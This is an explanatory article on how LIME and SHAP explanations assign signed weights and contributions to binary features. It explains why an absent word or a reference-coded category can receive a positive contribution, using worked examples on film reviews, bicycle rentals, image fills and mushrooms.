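# Binary features and negative weights in explanations of black-box predictions

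## What is a post-hoc explanation made of?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of one prediction by a trained machine-learning model, produced by a separate method. It is usually a short list of features, each with a signed number. The number is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if the feature lowered it. The two best-known methods are LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), and SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

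Such lists can, puzzlingly, include words that the text does not contain. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a worked example in the documentation of the SHAP software, explains a model that sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative ones. The first review praises *Twelve Monkeys* and is labelled "positive". Its explanation includes the feature "bad=0", which is zero because the reviewer never used the word "bad". According to the accompanying commentary, such missing words often matter as much as the words that are present. Whether it is fair to say that the model's rating rests partly on missing words depends on what exactly the feature is and what the number beside it measures.

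### The model and its stand-in

A post-hoc explanation concerns a trained model f, which takes an input x and returns a number. For a classifier, the number is typically the probability of one class. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each one separately. A method treats f as a black-box model when it uses only inputs and outputs. It can query f with any input, any number of times. The term describes how the method uses the model, so even a simple model can be treated as a black box. The film-review classifier, for example, is a logistic regression whose weights anyone can print out, but a method could still explain it without looking at them. The advantage of this approach is that the same method works for a random forest, a neural network, or any future type of classifier.

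Since f may be too complicated to describe directly, the method describes a simpler model g in its place. This is the surrogate model. It only has to imitate f near the one input at issue, and it may be badly wrong elsewhere. In LIME's usual form, and in SHAP, it is linear:

g(z) = w0 + w1 z1 + w2 z2 + … + wd zd

Each z stands for one feature of the explanation and equals either 0 or 1. The intercept w0 is the output of g when every z is 0. The weight w1 is the change in g when z1 switches from 0 to 1, whatever the values of the other features. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this form, and named the family "additive feature attribution methods".

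### Interpretable features

The z's need not correspond to anything that f receives as input. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode how words are used, and a weight on the 73rd number would mean nothing to a reader. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore explain predictions in terms of separate units that people can understand, here called interpretable features. For a text these are whole words, and for an image they are "super-pixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels. Verena Haunschmid gives a second reason for using super-pixels in her section on images in the chapter *LIME* of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Many pixels together make up the evidence for a class, so altering a few at random would barely change the prediction. Molnar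 adds an example from survey research, where a model may use statistical composites of the answers while the explanation refers to the original questions.

Interpretable features are usually written as a binary presence encoding, with a one for each feature that is present and a zero for each that is absent. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, describe how this works for different kinds of data. Software splits a sentence into words and gives each word a position in the vector. A vector of all ones represents the original sentence, and a vector with some zeros represents the sentence with those words removed. Images work the same way, with patches instead of words. In a table, a feature can count as present in another row when its value falls in the same range as in the row being explained. The encoding is local to one input, so a vector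 for one review has no position for a word that occurs only in another review.

The black-box model cannot take such a vector as input, so the method also needs a function that turns the ones and zeros back into a real input. Lundberg and Lee call it hₓ because it depends on x, the input being explained. For a text that the model represents by word counts, a one restores the word's original count and a zero sets the count to zero. For an image, a one leaves the patch unchanged and a zero paints it over, for instance in grey. The function must store everything the vector omits, such as the order of the words or the original pixels of each patch. The surrogate's output g(z) should be close to f(hₓ(z)) for vectors z near the row of ones.

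### The steps of LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It assumes that even a complex model is roughly linear on a small enough scale, as the guide to the R package lime states.

1. Perturb the input. LIME generates variations by switching features off at random. For a text this means deleting words; for a table it means drawing new values from the distributions in the training data. The Python software, also named lime, by default generates 5,000 variations for a row of a table and 1,000 for an image.
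2. Query the black-box model. The function h turns each variation into a real input, and f returns a prediction for it.
3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly closeness falls off. These closeness weights only determine how much each variation counts in the next step, and one should not confuse them with the weights w1 to wd.
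4. Fit the surrogate. LIME looks for the w's that minimise the sum, over all variations, of closeness × (f(h(z)) − g(z))². To keep the explanation short, the 2016 paper first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to zero, and then fits those K by least squares. The software defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients but keeps them all.
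5. Report the largest coefficients, in order of absolute size and with their signs. The default for tables is at most ten.

Molnar runs the procedure on a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree classifies as spam with a probability of 0.99. The comment has seven tokens (the smiley counts as one), so z has seven positions. Five of the variations look like this, with closeness measured simply as the share of tokens that remain:

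| What is left of the comment | z | Probability of spam | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is missing. A surrogate with an intercept of 0.17, a weight of 0.82 on "channel!" and zero on everything else reproduces all five probabilities exactly. In Molnar's output, "channel!" is also the only reported word with a nonzero weight. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", every reported weight is zero because no deletion changes the predicted class.

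### The idea of SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from the average prediction, the best guess when nothing is known about the input. It then reveals the input's features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. That change can depend on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. SHAP computes the average prediction and the expected outputs from a sample of inputs called the background data, which also supplies values for the features not yet revealed. By construction, the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a flat with a predicted price of €300,000, against an average prediction of €310,000.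 A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area of 50 m² +€10,000, the second floor nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average.

These credits are also the coefficients of a surrogate of the form above, but the z's have a slightly different meaning. In SHAP, a z of 1 means that the feature's value is known. That value may itself be zero, as it is for "bad" in the film review.

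Lundberg and Lee proved that only one choice of coefficients meets three conditions. First, g must equal f at the explained input. Second, a feature whose z is 0 at that input must receive no credit. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination with the others, its credit must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem as assuming a fixed "value function", the rule that determines the output when only some of the features are known.

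The same proof led to Kernel SHAP, which connects the two methods by obtaining SHAP values from LIME's regression with different closeness weights and no penalty on complexity. With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to variations with one or three features switched on and 0.125 to those with two. The all-zero and all-one vectors get infinite weight, so g has to match f exactly at both. LIME's closeness weight instead falls as a variation moves away from the original.

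### Weight and contribution

The signed number in an explanation can be either a weight or a contribution. A weight is the change in the output when a feature rises by one unit. A contribution is the amount credited to the feature for one prediction. It equals the weight times the difference between the feature's value and a reference value, at which the contribution is zero.

Take an invented linear model that predicts body mass from height alone:

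mass in kg = −66 + 80 × height in metres

The weight of height is 80 kg per metre for everyone. For a person of 1.60 m, the model predicts 62 kg. If the average height in the data is 1.70 m, the average prediction is 70 kg. Using that average height as the reference value, this person's height contributes 80 × (1.60 − 1.70) = −8 kg. The contribution is negative even though the weight is positive, because the model predicts a higher mass for taller people and this person is shorter than average. With zero as the reference value, the contribution would be 80 × 1.60 = 128 kg, added to the intercept of −66 kg.

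Changing the unit of measurement changes the weight but not the contribution. If the data give height in centimetres, the weight drops to 0.8 kg per centimetre, but the person is 10 cm below the average, so the contribution is still −8 kg. *Visual interpretation*, a teaching page with Molnar's text on linear regression, uses the same change of units to argue that weights are more meaningful when multiplied by the feature's value.

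LIME reports weights. In the words of *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review of the field, the coefficients of its linear model "serve as attribution scores for each feature". For texts and images this makes no numerical difference, because every feature of the explained input has the value 1 and the switched-off state is 0, so that the contribution is w × (1 − 0) = w. SHAP reports contributions. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee give the contribution of feature j as

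wj × (xj − average of xj)

The film-review example uses this formula, with the result in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive review to the probability of a negative one. For the word "bad", xj is zero, so any credit comes entirely from the distance to the average.

### Categories as columns of zeros and ones

Some data are binary before any explanation begins. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, and it cannot multiply the word "winter". The standard remedy is one-hot encoding, also known as one-of-K or dummy encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with a separate yes-or-no column for each category. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, lists linear models among those that need it. A row from a table of daily bicycle rentals would change like this:

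| Season (original) | Season: spring | Season: summer | Season: autumn | Season: winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The season was one column in the table but is now four inputs to the model, and a linear model may give each input its own weight. An explanation that lists each input can therefore contain both "Season: summer = 0" and "Season: winter = 1". If LIME's software receives the season as a single categorical column, it builds one binary feature, which is 1 for any variation whose season matches that of the explained row. This presence encoding represents the winter day's season with a single 1, while one-hot encoding uses a 1 and three zeros.

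## How can an absent feature with a negative weight raise a prediction?

A negative weight times zero is zero. If an explanation multiplies each weight by the plain value of its feature, an absent word gets no credit at all, whatever the sign of its weight. The positive number beside "bad=0" comes from the reference value r in the formula

contribution = w × (x − r)

where w is the weight and x the value of the feature. For an absent feature x is 0, so the contribution is −w × r. That is zero if r is 0. If r is above 0 and w is negative, the two minus signs cancel and the contribution is positive. Put in words, "bad" lowers the prediction, the average text contains some of it, and a text with none of it escapes that part of the reduction.

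### One word, three codings

Suppose a model predicts whether a review is positive from a single word, "bad". The word has a weight of −2 in log-odds and occurs in 30% of the background texts. The intercept is 1. A text without "bad" therefore has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of being positive, and a text with "bad" has log-odds of 1 − 2 = −1, or a 27% chance. More words would add more terms to the sum, but the reasoning below would be the same.

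In the usual coding, x is 1 for a text that contains "bad" and 0 for a text that does not, and the reference value is 0. The word's contribution is therefore −2 × (0 − 0) = 0 when it is absent and −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 when it is present. Its absence contributes nothing because the explanation starts from the intercept, which is already the prediction for a text without "bad".

Centring means subtracting the average from every value. The average of x over the background texts is 0.3, since 30% of the values are 1. The feature now contributes −2 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.6 for a text without "bad" and −2 × (1 − 0.3) = −1.4 for a text with it. These contributions are added to the average prediction, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

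Some analysts code an absent word as −1 and a present word as +1. The two states are then two units apart instead of one, so the weight halves from −2 to −1. An absent word therefore contributes −1 × −1 = +1, and a present word contributes −1. This is equivalent to using a reference value of 0.5 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

| Coding | Reference value r (on the 0/1 scale) | Intercept | Contribution if "bad" is absent | Contribution if "bad" is present |
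|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Centred on the background | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 |
| −1/+1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

In every row, intercept and contribution add up to 1 for the text without "bad" and to −1 for the text with it. The model has not changed, and neither has any prediction. A line of algebra shows why, with b for the original intercept:

b + w × x = (b + w × r) + w × (x − r)

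For any r, the amount w × r moves from the contribution to the intercept. Setting r = 1 is equivalent to reversing the feature's coding, so that it equals 1 for texts that lack "bad". The absence of the word then contributes the full +2, and its presence contributes nothing.

The two contributions differ by 2 in every row. This difference is the part of the explanation that does not depend on the reference value, and it means that adding "bad" to a text lowers its log-odds by 2. *Practical Regression Topics 1*, a statistics chapter for linguists, shows the same pattern in an ordinary regression, where switching a two-level factor from dummy coding to centred coding changes the meaning of the intercept but not the meaning of the factor's coefficient.

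Statisticians have names for all three rows. As te Grotenhuis, Pelzer and colleagues explain in *When size matters* (2016), dummy coding measures from a chosen reference category, effect coding from the unweighted mean of the categories, and weighted effect coding from the mean of the sample. In the example, these starting points are the intercepts 1, 0 and 0.4. The last two are easy to confuse. In a blog post about wages and college degrees, the economist Marc Bellemare recommended −1/+1 coding for finding the average wage, then added a correction because the intercept equals the overall average only if the two groups are the same size. Here 30% of texts contain "bad", so the −1/+1 intercept (0) differs from the average prediction (0.4).

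### Can the data decide between the codings?

All three codings predict the same thing for every text, so the predictions cannot show which one to use. Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018) reach this conclusion in *Interpreting the Ising Model* for a model of how yes-or-no variables influence one another in pairs, which psychologists use for symptoms and attitudes. They prove for a two-variable example that the 0/1 and −1/+1 versions are statistically equivalent, and argue that the choice must depend on what the two states mean. They find −1/+1 more plausible for opposites, such as agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. For presence or absence, 0/1 may fit better because it can express the belief that absence has no influence. For example, fatigue plausibly leads to poor concentration, but it is less clear that a lack of fatigue improves concentration.

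By that standard, a missing word should be treated like the missing symptom, since a reviewer who never writes "bad" has not written the opposite of "bad". The argument is weaker for a feature such as "agreed to the terms: FALSE", where FALSE is itself an answer. It also concerns only which reading is sensible, and does not show that the +0.6 was miscalculated.

When features interact, the reference value of one feature also affects the weight of another, so a reader cannot interpret either weight without knowing both codings. In the example of Haslbeck and colleagues, with 1,000 simulated observations of two variables, each variable's own coefficient is 0.251 in 0/1 coding and 0.318 in −1/+1 coding. Changing only the unit would have halved the coefficient. The 0/1 coefficient describes the variable when the other variable is 0, whereas the −1/+1 coefficient averages over both states of the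 other. Duke Global Health Institute's *Core Guide Dummy and Effect Coding* (2020) illustrates the same point with a trial of two subsidies. In dummy coding, the coefficient of the first subsidy is its effect on people who do not receive the second.

### The reference value in SHAP

SHAP's rule for a linear model gives the centred row of the table. Before SHAP reveals any words, the expected output is the average prediction, 0.4. Once it reveals that "bad" is absent, the expected output is 1.0, so the credit is +0.6. If the model has other words, their terms are the same just before and just after this step, so they cancel out of the difference. Every order of revealing the words therefore gives +0.6, and so does the average over orders.

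Lundberg and Lee credit this centred formula to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) helped bring Shapley values to the explanation of predictions. Lundberg and Lee's own statement of the formula mistakenly pairs the centred contributions with the model's original intercept b, so the sum doesn't equal the prediction. For the text without "bad", it would be 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 instead of 1. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the version that does add up to the prediction. Its starting value is b plus the sum of each weight times its feature's average, which in the example is 1 + (−2 × 0.3) = 0.4.

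The average comes from the background data, so the choice of those data determines the reference value. Suppose the background consisted of reviews of unpopular films, 60% of which contain "bad". The word's absence would then contribute −2 × (0 − 0.6) = +1.2. Against a background of enthusiastic reviews, 5% of which contain "bad", it would contribute +0.1. The model is the same in both cases, but the text is compared with a different group of reviews. Aas and colleagues describe a similar difference between SHAP and LIME, using the probability that person A crashes a car. The SHAP values add up to the difference between A's probability and the average for everyone with a driving licence, while LIME's add up to the difference between A's probability and an average over people similar to A.

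DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods for explaining neural networks, differ in their reference values. The user of DeepLIFT chooses a reference value for each input, meant to be typical and uninformative, and DeepLIFT credits the input with the effect of moving from that value to its actual one. Lundberg and Lee report that layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference values fixed at zero. For the one-word model, DeepLIFT with a reference of 0.3 would assign +0.6 to the absence of "bad", and layer-wise relevance propagation would assign it zero.

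The simple formula assumes that features are independent, but words are not. For instance, reviews that contain "bad" are more likely to contain "awful". Aas and colleagues calculate the expected output from the values that the other features are likely to have, given those already revealed. With this method, a word's absence can raise a prediction even if its own weight is not negative. For example, "bad" might have a weight of 0 and "awful" a weight of −2, with the two words always occurring together, in 30% of texts. For a text with neither word, revealing the absence of "bad" first also reveals that "awful" is absent, so "bad" gets the whole +0.6. If the absence of "awful" is revealed first, "awful" gets +0.6 and "bad" gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each word gets +0.3. Under the independence assumption, "awful" would get +0.6 and "bad" would get 0.

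Aas and colleagues warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. In this example, though, their alternative assigns a contribution to a word that the model ignores. Which explanation is wrong depends on whether the reader wants to know what the model does with the word or what the word indicates about the rest of the text.

The formula partly holds for nonlinear models. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) derives the Shapley values of a second-order approximation to a model, which describes the model near the explained input by its slopes and curvature. The first term is slope × (x − average of x), which is the linear formula with the local slope in place of the weight. The other two terms are corrections that are zero when the model is linear. One depends on curvature and on how far the features are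 from their averages, and the other depends on curvature and on how much the features vary together. In a curved model, an absent feature with a negative slope will therefore often get a positive contribution, but the corrections can shrink it or reverse its sign. The second correction can also give a nonzero contribution to a feature whose value equals its average.

### The film reviews again

SHAP's IMDB tutorial applies the centred formula to a model that classifies 85% of 5,000 test reviews correctly. The model's inputs are TF-IDF values instead of ones and zeros. A word's TF-IDF value in a text rises with the number of times it occurs there and falls with the number of texts that contain it. SHAP's code keeps only words that occur in at least ten of the 20,000 training reviews, so every word in the vocabulary has an average value above zero. Every absent word with a nonzero weight therefore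 receives credit opposite in sign to its weight.

The credit is tiny for most words. On a 0/1 scale, a word found in ten of 20,000 texts averages 0.0005, so with a weight of −2 its absence would contribute +0.001. The credit for "bad" is larger because the word is common in reviews and presumably has a large negative weight.

The tutorial's remark about the importance of absent words follows largely from centring. Among 100 texts in the one-word example, 70 lack "bad" and get +0.6 each, for a total of +42. The other 30 contain it and get −1.4 each, for a total of −42. The two totals cancel for any word and any weight because deviations from an average add up to zero. Summed over the whole background, a word's absence therefore receives as much credit as its presence, with the opposite sign. If the reference value were zero, the same logistic regression would give absent words no credit in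 any review.

It is still fair to say that the absence of "bad" raised the rating of the *Twelve Monkeys* review, as long as the statement includes the comparison with an average review. The plot's label gives the feature's value, 0, and the bar's length gives its contribution, but the average that connects the two does not appear beside them. A reader who tries to check the bar by multiplying the weight by the value will get zero.

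Two consecutive sentences in the tutorial's commentary contradict each other. The first reads "higher SHAP values means the review is more likely to be negative", but according to the second, the red features, which have positive SHAP values, increase the chance of a positive review. The first sentence is wrong. The code prints "Positive" for reviews labelled True, and True also stands for positive sentiment in SHAP's documentation of the data set. Logistic regression models the log-odds of True, so a higher SHAP value means the review is more likely to be positive. The error is still in the current version.

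An older SHAP version of the tutorial has the same contradiction. That version used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, and words with zero weight get no credit whether they are present or absent. It also named "and" as the most important word. The sentence about the direction of the scale stayed the same when both details changed. Anyone who believes that sentence will take a positive bar beside "bad=0" to mean that avoiding the word "bad" made the review more negative.

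### Standardised numbers

The same arithmetic applies to standardised numerical features, even though they are never absent. Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Every value below the average becomes negative, so multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive result.

Humidity, for example, lowers the number of bicycle rentals. Suppose each percentage point of humidity reduces rentals by 1.5, the average humidity is 60% and the standard deviation is 20 points. At 40% humidity, the raw feature with a reference value of zero contributes −1.5 × 40 = −60 rentals. After standardisation, the same humidity has the value −1 and the weight is −30 per standard deviation, so the contribution is −30 × −1 = +30. Humidity lowers the prediction in the first calculation and raises it in the second. Both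 are correct, because the first compares the day with a day of no humidity and the second compares it with a day of average humidity. The intercept changes to offset the difference of 90 rentals, so the prediction is the same. For weather, the average is the more natural comparison, because no bicycles are rented at 0% humidity.

Software that standardises every column treats yes-or-no features the same way. A feature that is 1 in 30% of texts has a standard deviation of about 0.46. After standardisation, the absence of "bad" becomes about −0.65 and the weight becomes about −0.92. Their product is +0.6, the same contribution as in the centred row.

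### Categories

The four one-hot season columns always add up to 1, so a linear model with an intercept does not need all of them. Modellers usually leave one out, which fixes its weight at zero. *Generalized Linear Models*, a page in the documentation of PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable machine learning, warns that the choice of omitted column can affect how one interprets the others.

Suppose that a model predicts 2,000 rentals on a winter day, 4,000 in spring, 6,000 in summer and 4,000 in autumn, and that the four seasons are equally common in the data. Each column then has an average of 0.25. For a winter day, the centred contributions are as follows:

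| Column | Weight, with winter left out | Contribution | Weight, with summer left out | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring = 0 | +2,000 | −500 | −2,000 | +500 |
| Summer = 0 | +4,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn = 0 | +2,000 | −500 | −2,000 | +500 |
| Winter = 1 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 | −3,000 |
| All four | | −2,000 | | −2,000 |

The two models predict the same number of rentals for every day of the year, and both explanations use the average as the reference value. Yet "Spring = 0" lowers the prediction by 500 in one and raises it by 500 in the other. The sign depends only on which column the modeller left out. The total for the season is −2,000 in both, because it compares a winter day with an average day and does not depend on the individual weights. The positive contributions on the right show an absent feature with a negative weight raising a prediction, but a reader can't learn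 anything useful about spring from them.

### Two plots of one bicycle model

PiML lets the user switch centring on and off, and its documentation shows the results of both. In PiML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, the black-box model is XGB2, which is built from many small decision trees and predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The explanation is for a row from 11 am. PiML fits a linear surrogate with the lasso and plots each feature's weight and effect, where the effect is the weight times the feature's value.

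Without centring, the hour of the day has the largest effect, followed by the felt temperature and the humidity. With centring, which is the default, the effect of the hour becomes negligible. The PiML page explains that 11 am is close to the average hour and that the intercept now includes most of the hour's contribution. In an invented example, the hours run from 0 to 23, with an average of about 11.5, and each later hour adds 10 rentals. The uncentred effect at 11 am, relative to midnight, would be 10 × 11 = +110. The centred effect, relative to the average hour, would be 10 × (11 − 11.5) = −5.

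The PiML page also warns that LIME's random variations can change the explanation from one run to the next, so some of the difference between the two plots may be noise. PiML's page on linear models has a cleaner example, because the weights are the model's own and no sampling is involved. Humidity's contribution drops from large to negligible there in the same way, because the humidity in the explained row is close to average.

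PiML's argument for centring is that an uncentred effect is arbitrary, because the intercept can absorb it without changing the prediction. This is true, but the intercept can absorb centred effects too. Centring is a convention that gives every feature the same reference, the average, which still depends on the data used to compute it. The choice of reference also affects what people see. PiML's plots show only the ten largest contributions, so in a model with many features, the reference value can determine whether the hour of the day appears in the explanation.

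## What does "absent" mean in a text, an image and a table?

In the one-word model, a zero meant that the text did not contain "bad". In LIME's variations, a zero is an instruction to change the input. The software deletes a word from a text, paints over a region of an image, or replaces a value in a table with a different one. A weight measures the difference between a feature's two states, so readers can't interpret it without knowing what a zero means for that feature.

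*Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) traces these differences to the black-box model. Text classifiers usually accept input of any length, so a sentence that lacks a word is still a valid input. Image classifiers cannot handle missing pixels, and models for tables usually need a value in every column. For images and tables, someone therefore has to choose what the explanation method does instead of removing pixels or values.

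### Deleting words

By default, lime deletes every occurrence of a word at once. A review that uses "great" three times has one feature for the word, and setting it to zero removes all three. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes how LIME chooses which words to delete. For a text with d different words, it draws the number of deletions from 1 to d, all equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. For a review with 99 different words, the average variation lacks 50 of them. The weight on "great" is therefore closer to the average effect of deleting it from reviews that have lost many other words too than to the effect of deleting it from an otherwise intact review. The closeness weights do, however, favour variations with fewer deletions.

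LIME's features for a text are only the words that occur in it, so LIME can never list "bad=0" for a review without "bad". SHAP could list it because the film-review model works on a table with one column for each word in the vocabulary.

Sokol and Flach consider deletion the most natural of the three operations, since people can read the shortened text and judge it. But deleting a word can completely change the text's meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves "The film is bad", so a zero for "not" represents a text with the opposite opinion. Deleting "bad" leaves "The film is not", which no reviewer would write. Sokol and Flach suggest treating groups of neighbouring words as single features. With "not bad" as one feature, a zero leaves "The film is", which is incomplete but expresses no opinion.

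For classifiers that use word order, lime has a second mode that treats each position in the text as a separate feature, so a word can matter the first time it appears but not the second. In this mode, a zero replaces the word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. Later words keep their positions, but the model has probably never seen the placeholder before. ferret, a Python package for explaining transformer models, lets users choose how its version of LIME hides a token, and masks it by default. Many transformer models learned to predict masked words during training, so a mask signals to them that a word is missing, whereas deletion does not.

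### Painting over regions

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, a zero for an image region means that the super-pixel is greyed out. Sokol and Flach report that the software usually fills the super-pixel with its own average colour. Users can choose another colour with the parameter hide_color, which lime's documentation lists as "TODO" without describing it.

The colour can matter a great deal. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84%, divided it into 11 super-pixels and covered all but one of them:

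| Fill for the ten covered regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
| The average colour of each region | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

Together, the ten regions account for 6 percentage points of the prediction with the first fill and 69 with black. A surrogate that reproduced these numbers would have ten weights adding up to 0.06 with the first fill and 0.69 with black, for the same photograph and classifier. Average colours only blur the picture, because many regions were already almost uniform. Random colours hide the content of each region but leave the outlines between regions visible, and in this photograph the outlines reveal a lot. Black also hides the outlines between covered regions.

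Sokol and Flach repeated the test on many photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a neural network called Inception v3. They compared eleven ways of choosing the fill and divided the images into between 5 and 40 regions. They covered progressively more regions, using 100 random patterns at each step, and recorded the squared change in the probability of the top class for each pattern. Average colours changed the probability least, and the gap between them and the other fills widened as the regions became smaller, since a small region is more likely to have a single colour. The other ten fills gave nearly identical results, so the large difference between random colours and black in the dog photograph seems unusual.

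Sokol and Flach conclude that explanations should avoid average colours. Their score supports this if a larger change in the prediction means the fill has removed more information. But a black shape could also lower the probability by making the photograph unlike anything in the training data, and the score cannot separate the two effects. No colour is certain to be neutral, either. Blue, for instance, may suggest sky or water, and they leave the choice of colour as an open question. Painting another object over the region, or filling it with a plausible background, would look more natural, but both are difficult to automate.

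How the image is divided into regions also affects the result. Software usually draws the boundaries along edges in the image, which don't always follow the objects a person would name. If a boundary cuts a dog's head in two, covering one half leaves the other visible, and the classifier may still recognise the dog. Neither half then gets the weight the whole head would have received.

Sokol and Flach use their results to question a well-known example from the 2016 LIME paper, in which the explanation showed that a classifier used snow in the background to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs. If LIME fills a snowy region with its average colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow, so the prediction would barely change and the explanation would miss any role the snow played. This is a good reason to distrust a low weight on snow. It is a weaker objection to the published example, where snow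 stood out, because a poor fill pushes the weight of snow towards zero. The objection also assumes that LIME fills regions with their average colour, whereas the LIME paper describes filling them with grey.

Some properties of an image have no "off" state in this scheme. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so covering individual regions cannot show that the model relies on it.

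### Matching values in a table

A value in a table cannot disappear, so it counts as "present" when it agrees with the explained row, as in the season example. For numbers, requiring an exact match would be very strict. In an example from Sokol and Flach, the explained product contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g, and both 0 g and 100 g count as "absent". By default, LIME relaxes the requirement by dividing numerical columns into ranges and accepting any value in the same range as the explained one.

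The explained row matches itself in every column, so its encoding is all ones. To make each variation, the software draws a value for every column according to how often that value occurs in the training data, and records a 1 if it matches the explained row's value. A zero means only that the variation has some other value in that column, so it does not determine the new input as deleting a word does. The black-box model receives whichever value the software drew.

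The tutorial for the lime software gives an example with mushrooms. A random forest, which classifies every mushroom in the test set correctly, gives one mushroom with a foul odour a probability of 1.0 of being poisonous. The explanation contains the feature "odor=foul" with a positive weight. To check that weight, the tutorial changes the odour, leaves everything else as it was, and queries the forest again:

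| Odour | Share of mushrooms without a foul odour | Probability of poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59% | 0.70 |
| spicy | 10% | 0.88 |
| fishy | 10% | 0.89 |
| almond | 7% | 0.86 |
| anise | 7% | 0.87 |
| pungent | 4% | 0.89 |
| creosote | 3% | 0.89 |
| musty | under 1% | 0.88 |

Weighted by these shares, the average probability is 0.77, a drop of 0.23. The surrogate's figure is 0.26, although it also appears as 0.24 in the tutorial's text. According to the tutorial, the drop and the surrogate's figure need not match exactly, because the check changes only the odour, while the surrogate is fitted to variations in which all the features may change at once.

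A mushroom that does not smell foul can have any of eight other odour values, so the drop of 0.23 is an average over eight different changes. Most of the drop comes from odourless mushrooms, which are the most common alternative and have the lowest probability. If all eight values were equally common, the same forest and the same eight probabilities would give an average of 0.86 and a drop of only 0.14. The weight on "odor=foul" therefore depends partly on which other mushrooms are in the training data. The closeness weights do not correct for this, because the software computes closeness from the ones and zeros, which makes every other odour value equally distant from foul.

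Averaging over the alternatives can also hide an effect completely. In the earlier bicycle example, the model predicts 4,000 rentals on a spring day, and its predictions for the other three seasons also average (2,000 + 6,000 + 4,000) / 3 = 4,000. The weight on "season = spring" is therefore zero, although changing the season to winter or summer would change the prediction by 2,000.

For a winter day, the other seasons average about 4,667, so the LIME weight on "season = winter" is 2,000 − 4,667 = −2,667. The SHAP value for the same season was −2,000. The numbers differ because LIME compares the winter day with days in other seasons, while SHAP compares it with all days, including those in winter. A quarter of all days are winter days, so the formula from the previous section converts the LIME weight into the SHAP value: −2,667 × (1 − 0.25) = −2,000.

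### When a value of 0 is coded as 1

The matching rule also explains a result that a LIME user posted about on Stack Overflow. LIME had given a positive weight to a feature called LandUse6, whose value was 0. The user found this unintuitive and asked how to interpret it. An archived copy of the page shows no answers.

LandUse6 is 0 in the data, but the weight applies to the statement "LandUse6 = 0". That statement is true of the explained row, so the surrogate receives a 1. The positive weight means that the surrogate predicts a higher output when LandUse6 is 0 than when it is 1.

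If x is the original column and z is LIME's feature, then z = 1 − x for a row where x is 0. With an intercept b and a weight v on z, the surrogate is

b + v × z = b + v × (1 − x) = (b + v) − v × x

The weight on "LandUse6 = 0" is therefore the negative of the weight on "LandUse6 = 1". If the user's software reported +0.05 for the first, the weight on the second would be −0.05. So "this plot does not have land use 6, which raised the prediction" and "land use 6 lowers the prediction" describe the same finding.

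The two weights are exact opposites only if they come from the same variations with the same closeness weights. LIME's explanation of another row, where LandUse6 is 1, uses different closeness weights and a new random sample, so the weight it gives LandUse6 will usually differ in size. The reversal also fails for features with more than two values. You can't work out the weight on "season = summer" from the weight on "season = winter", because a day outside winter could be in any of three other seasons.

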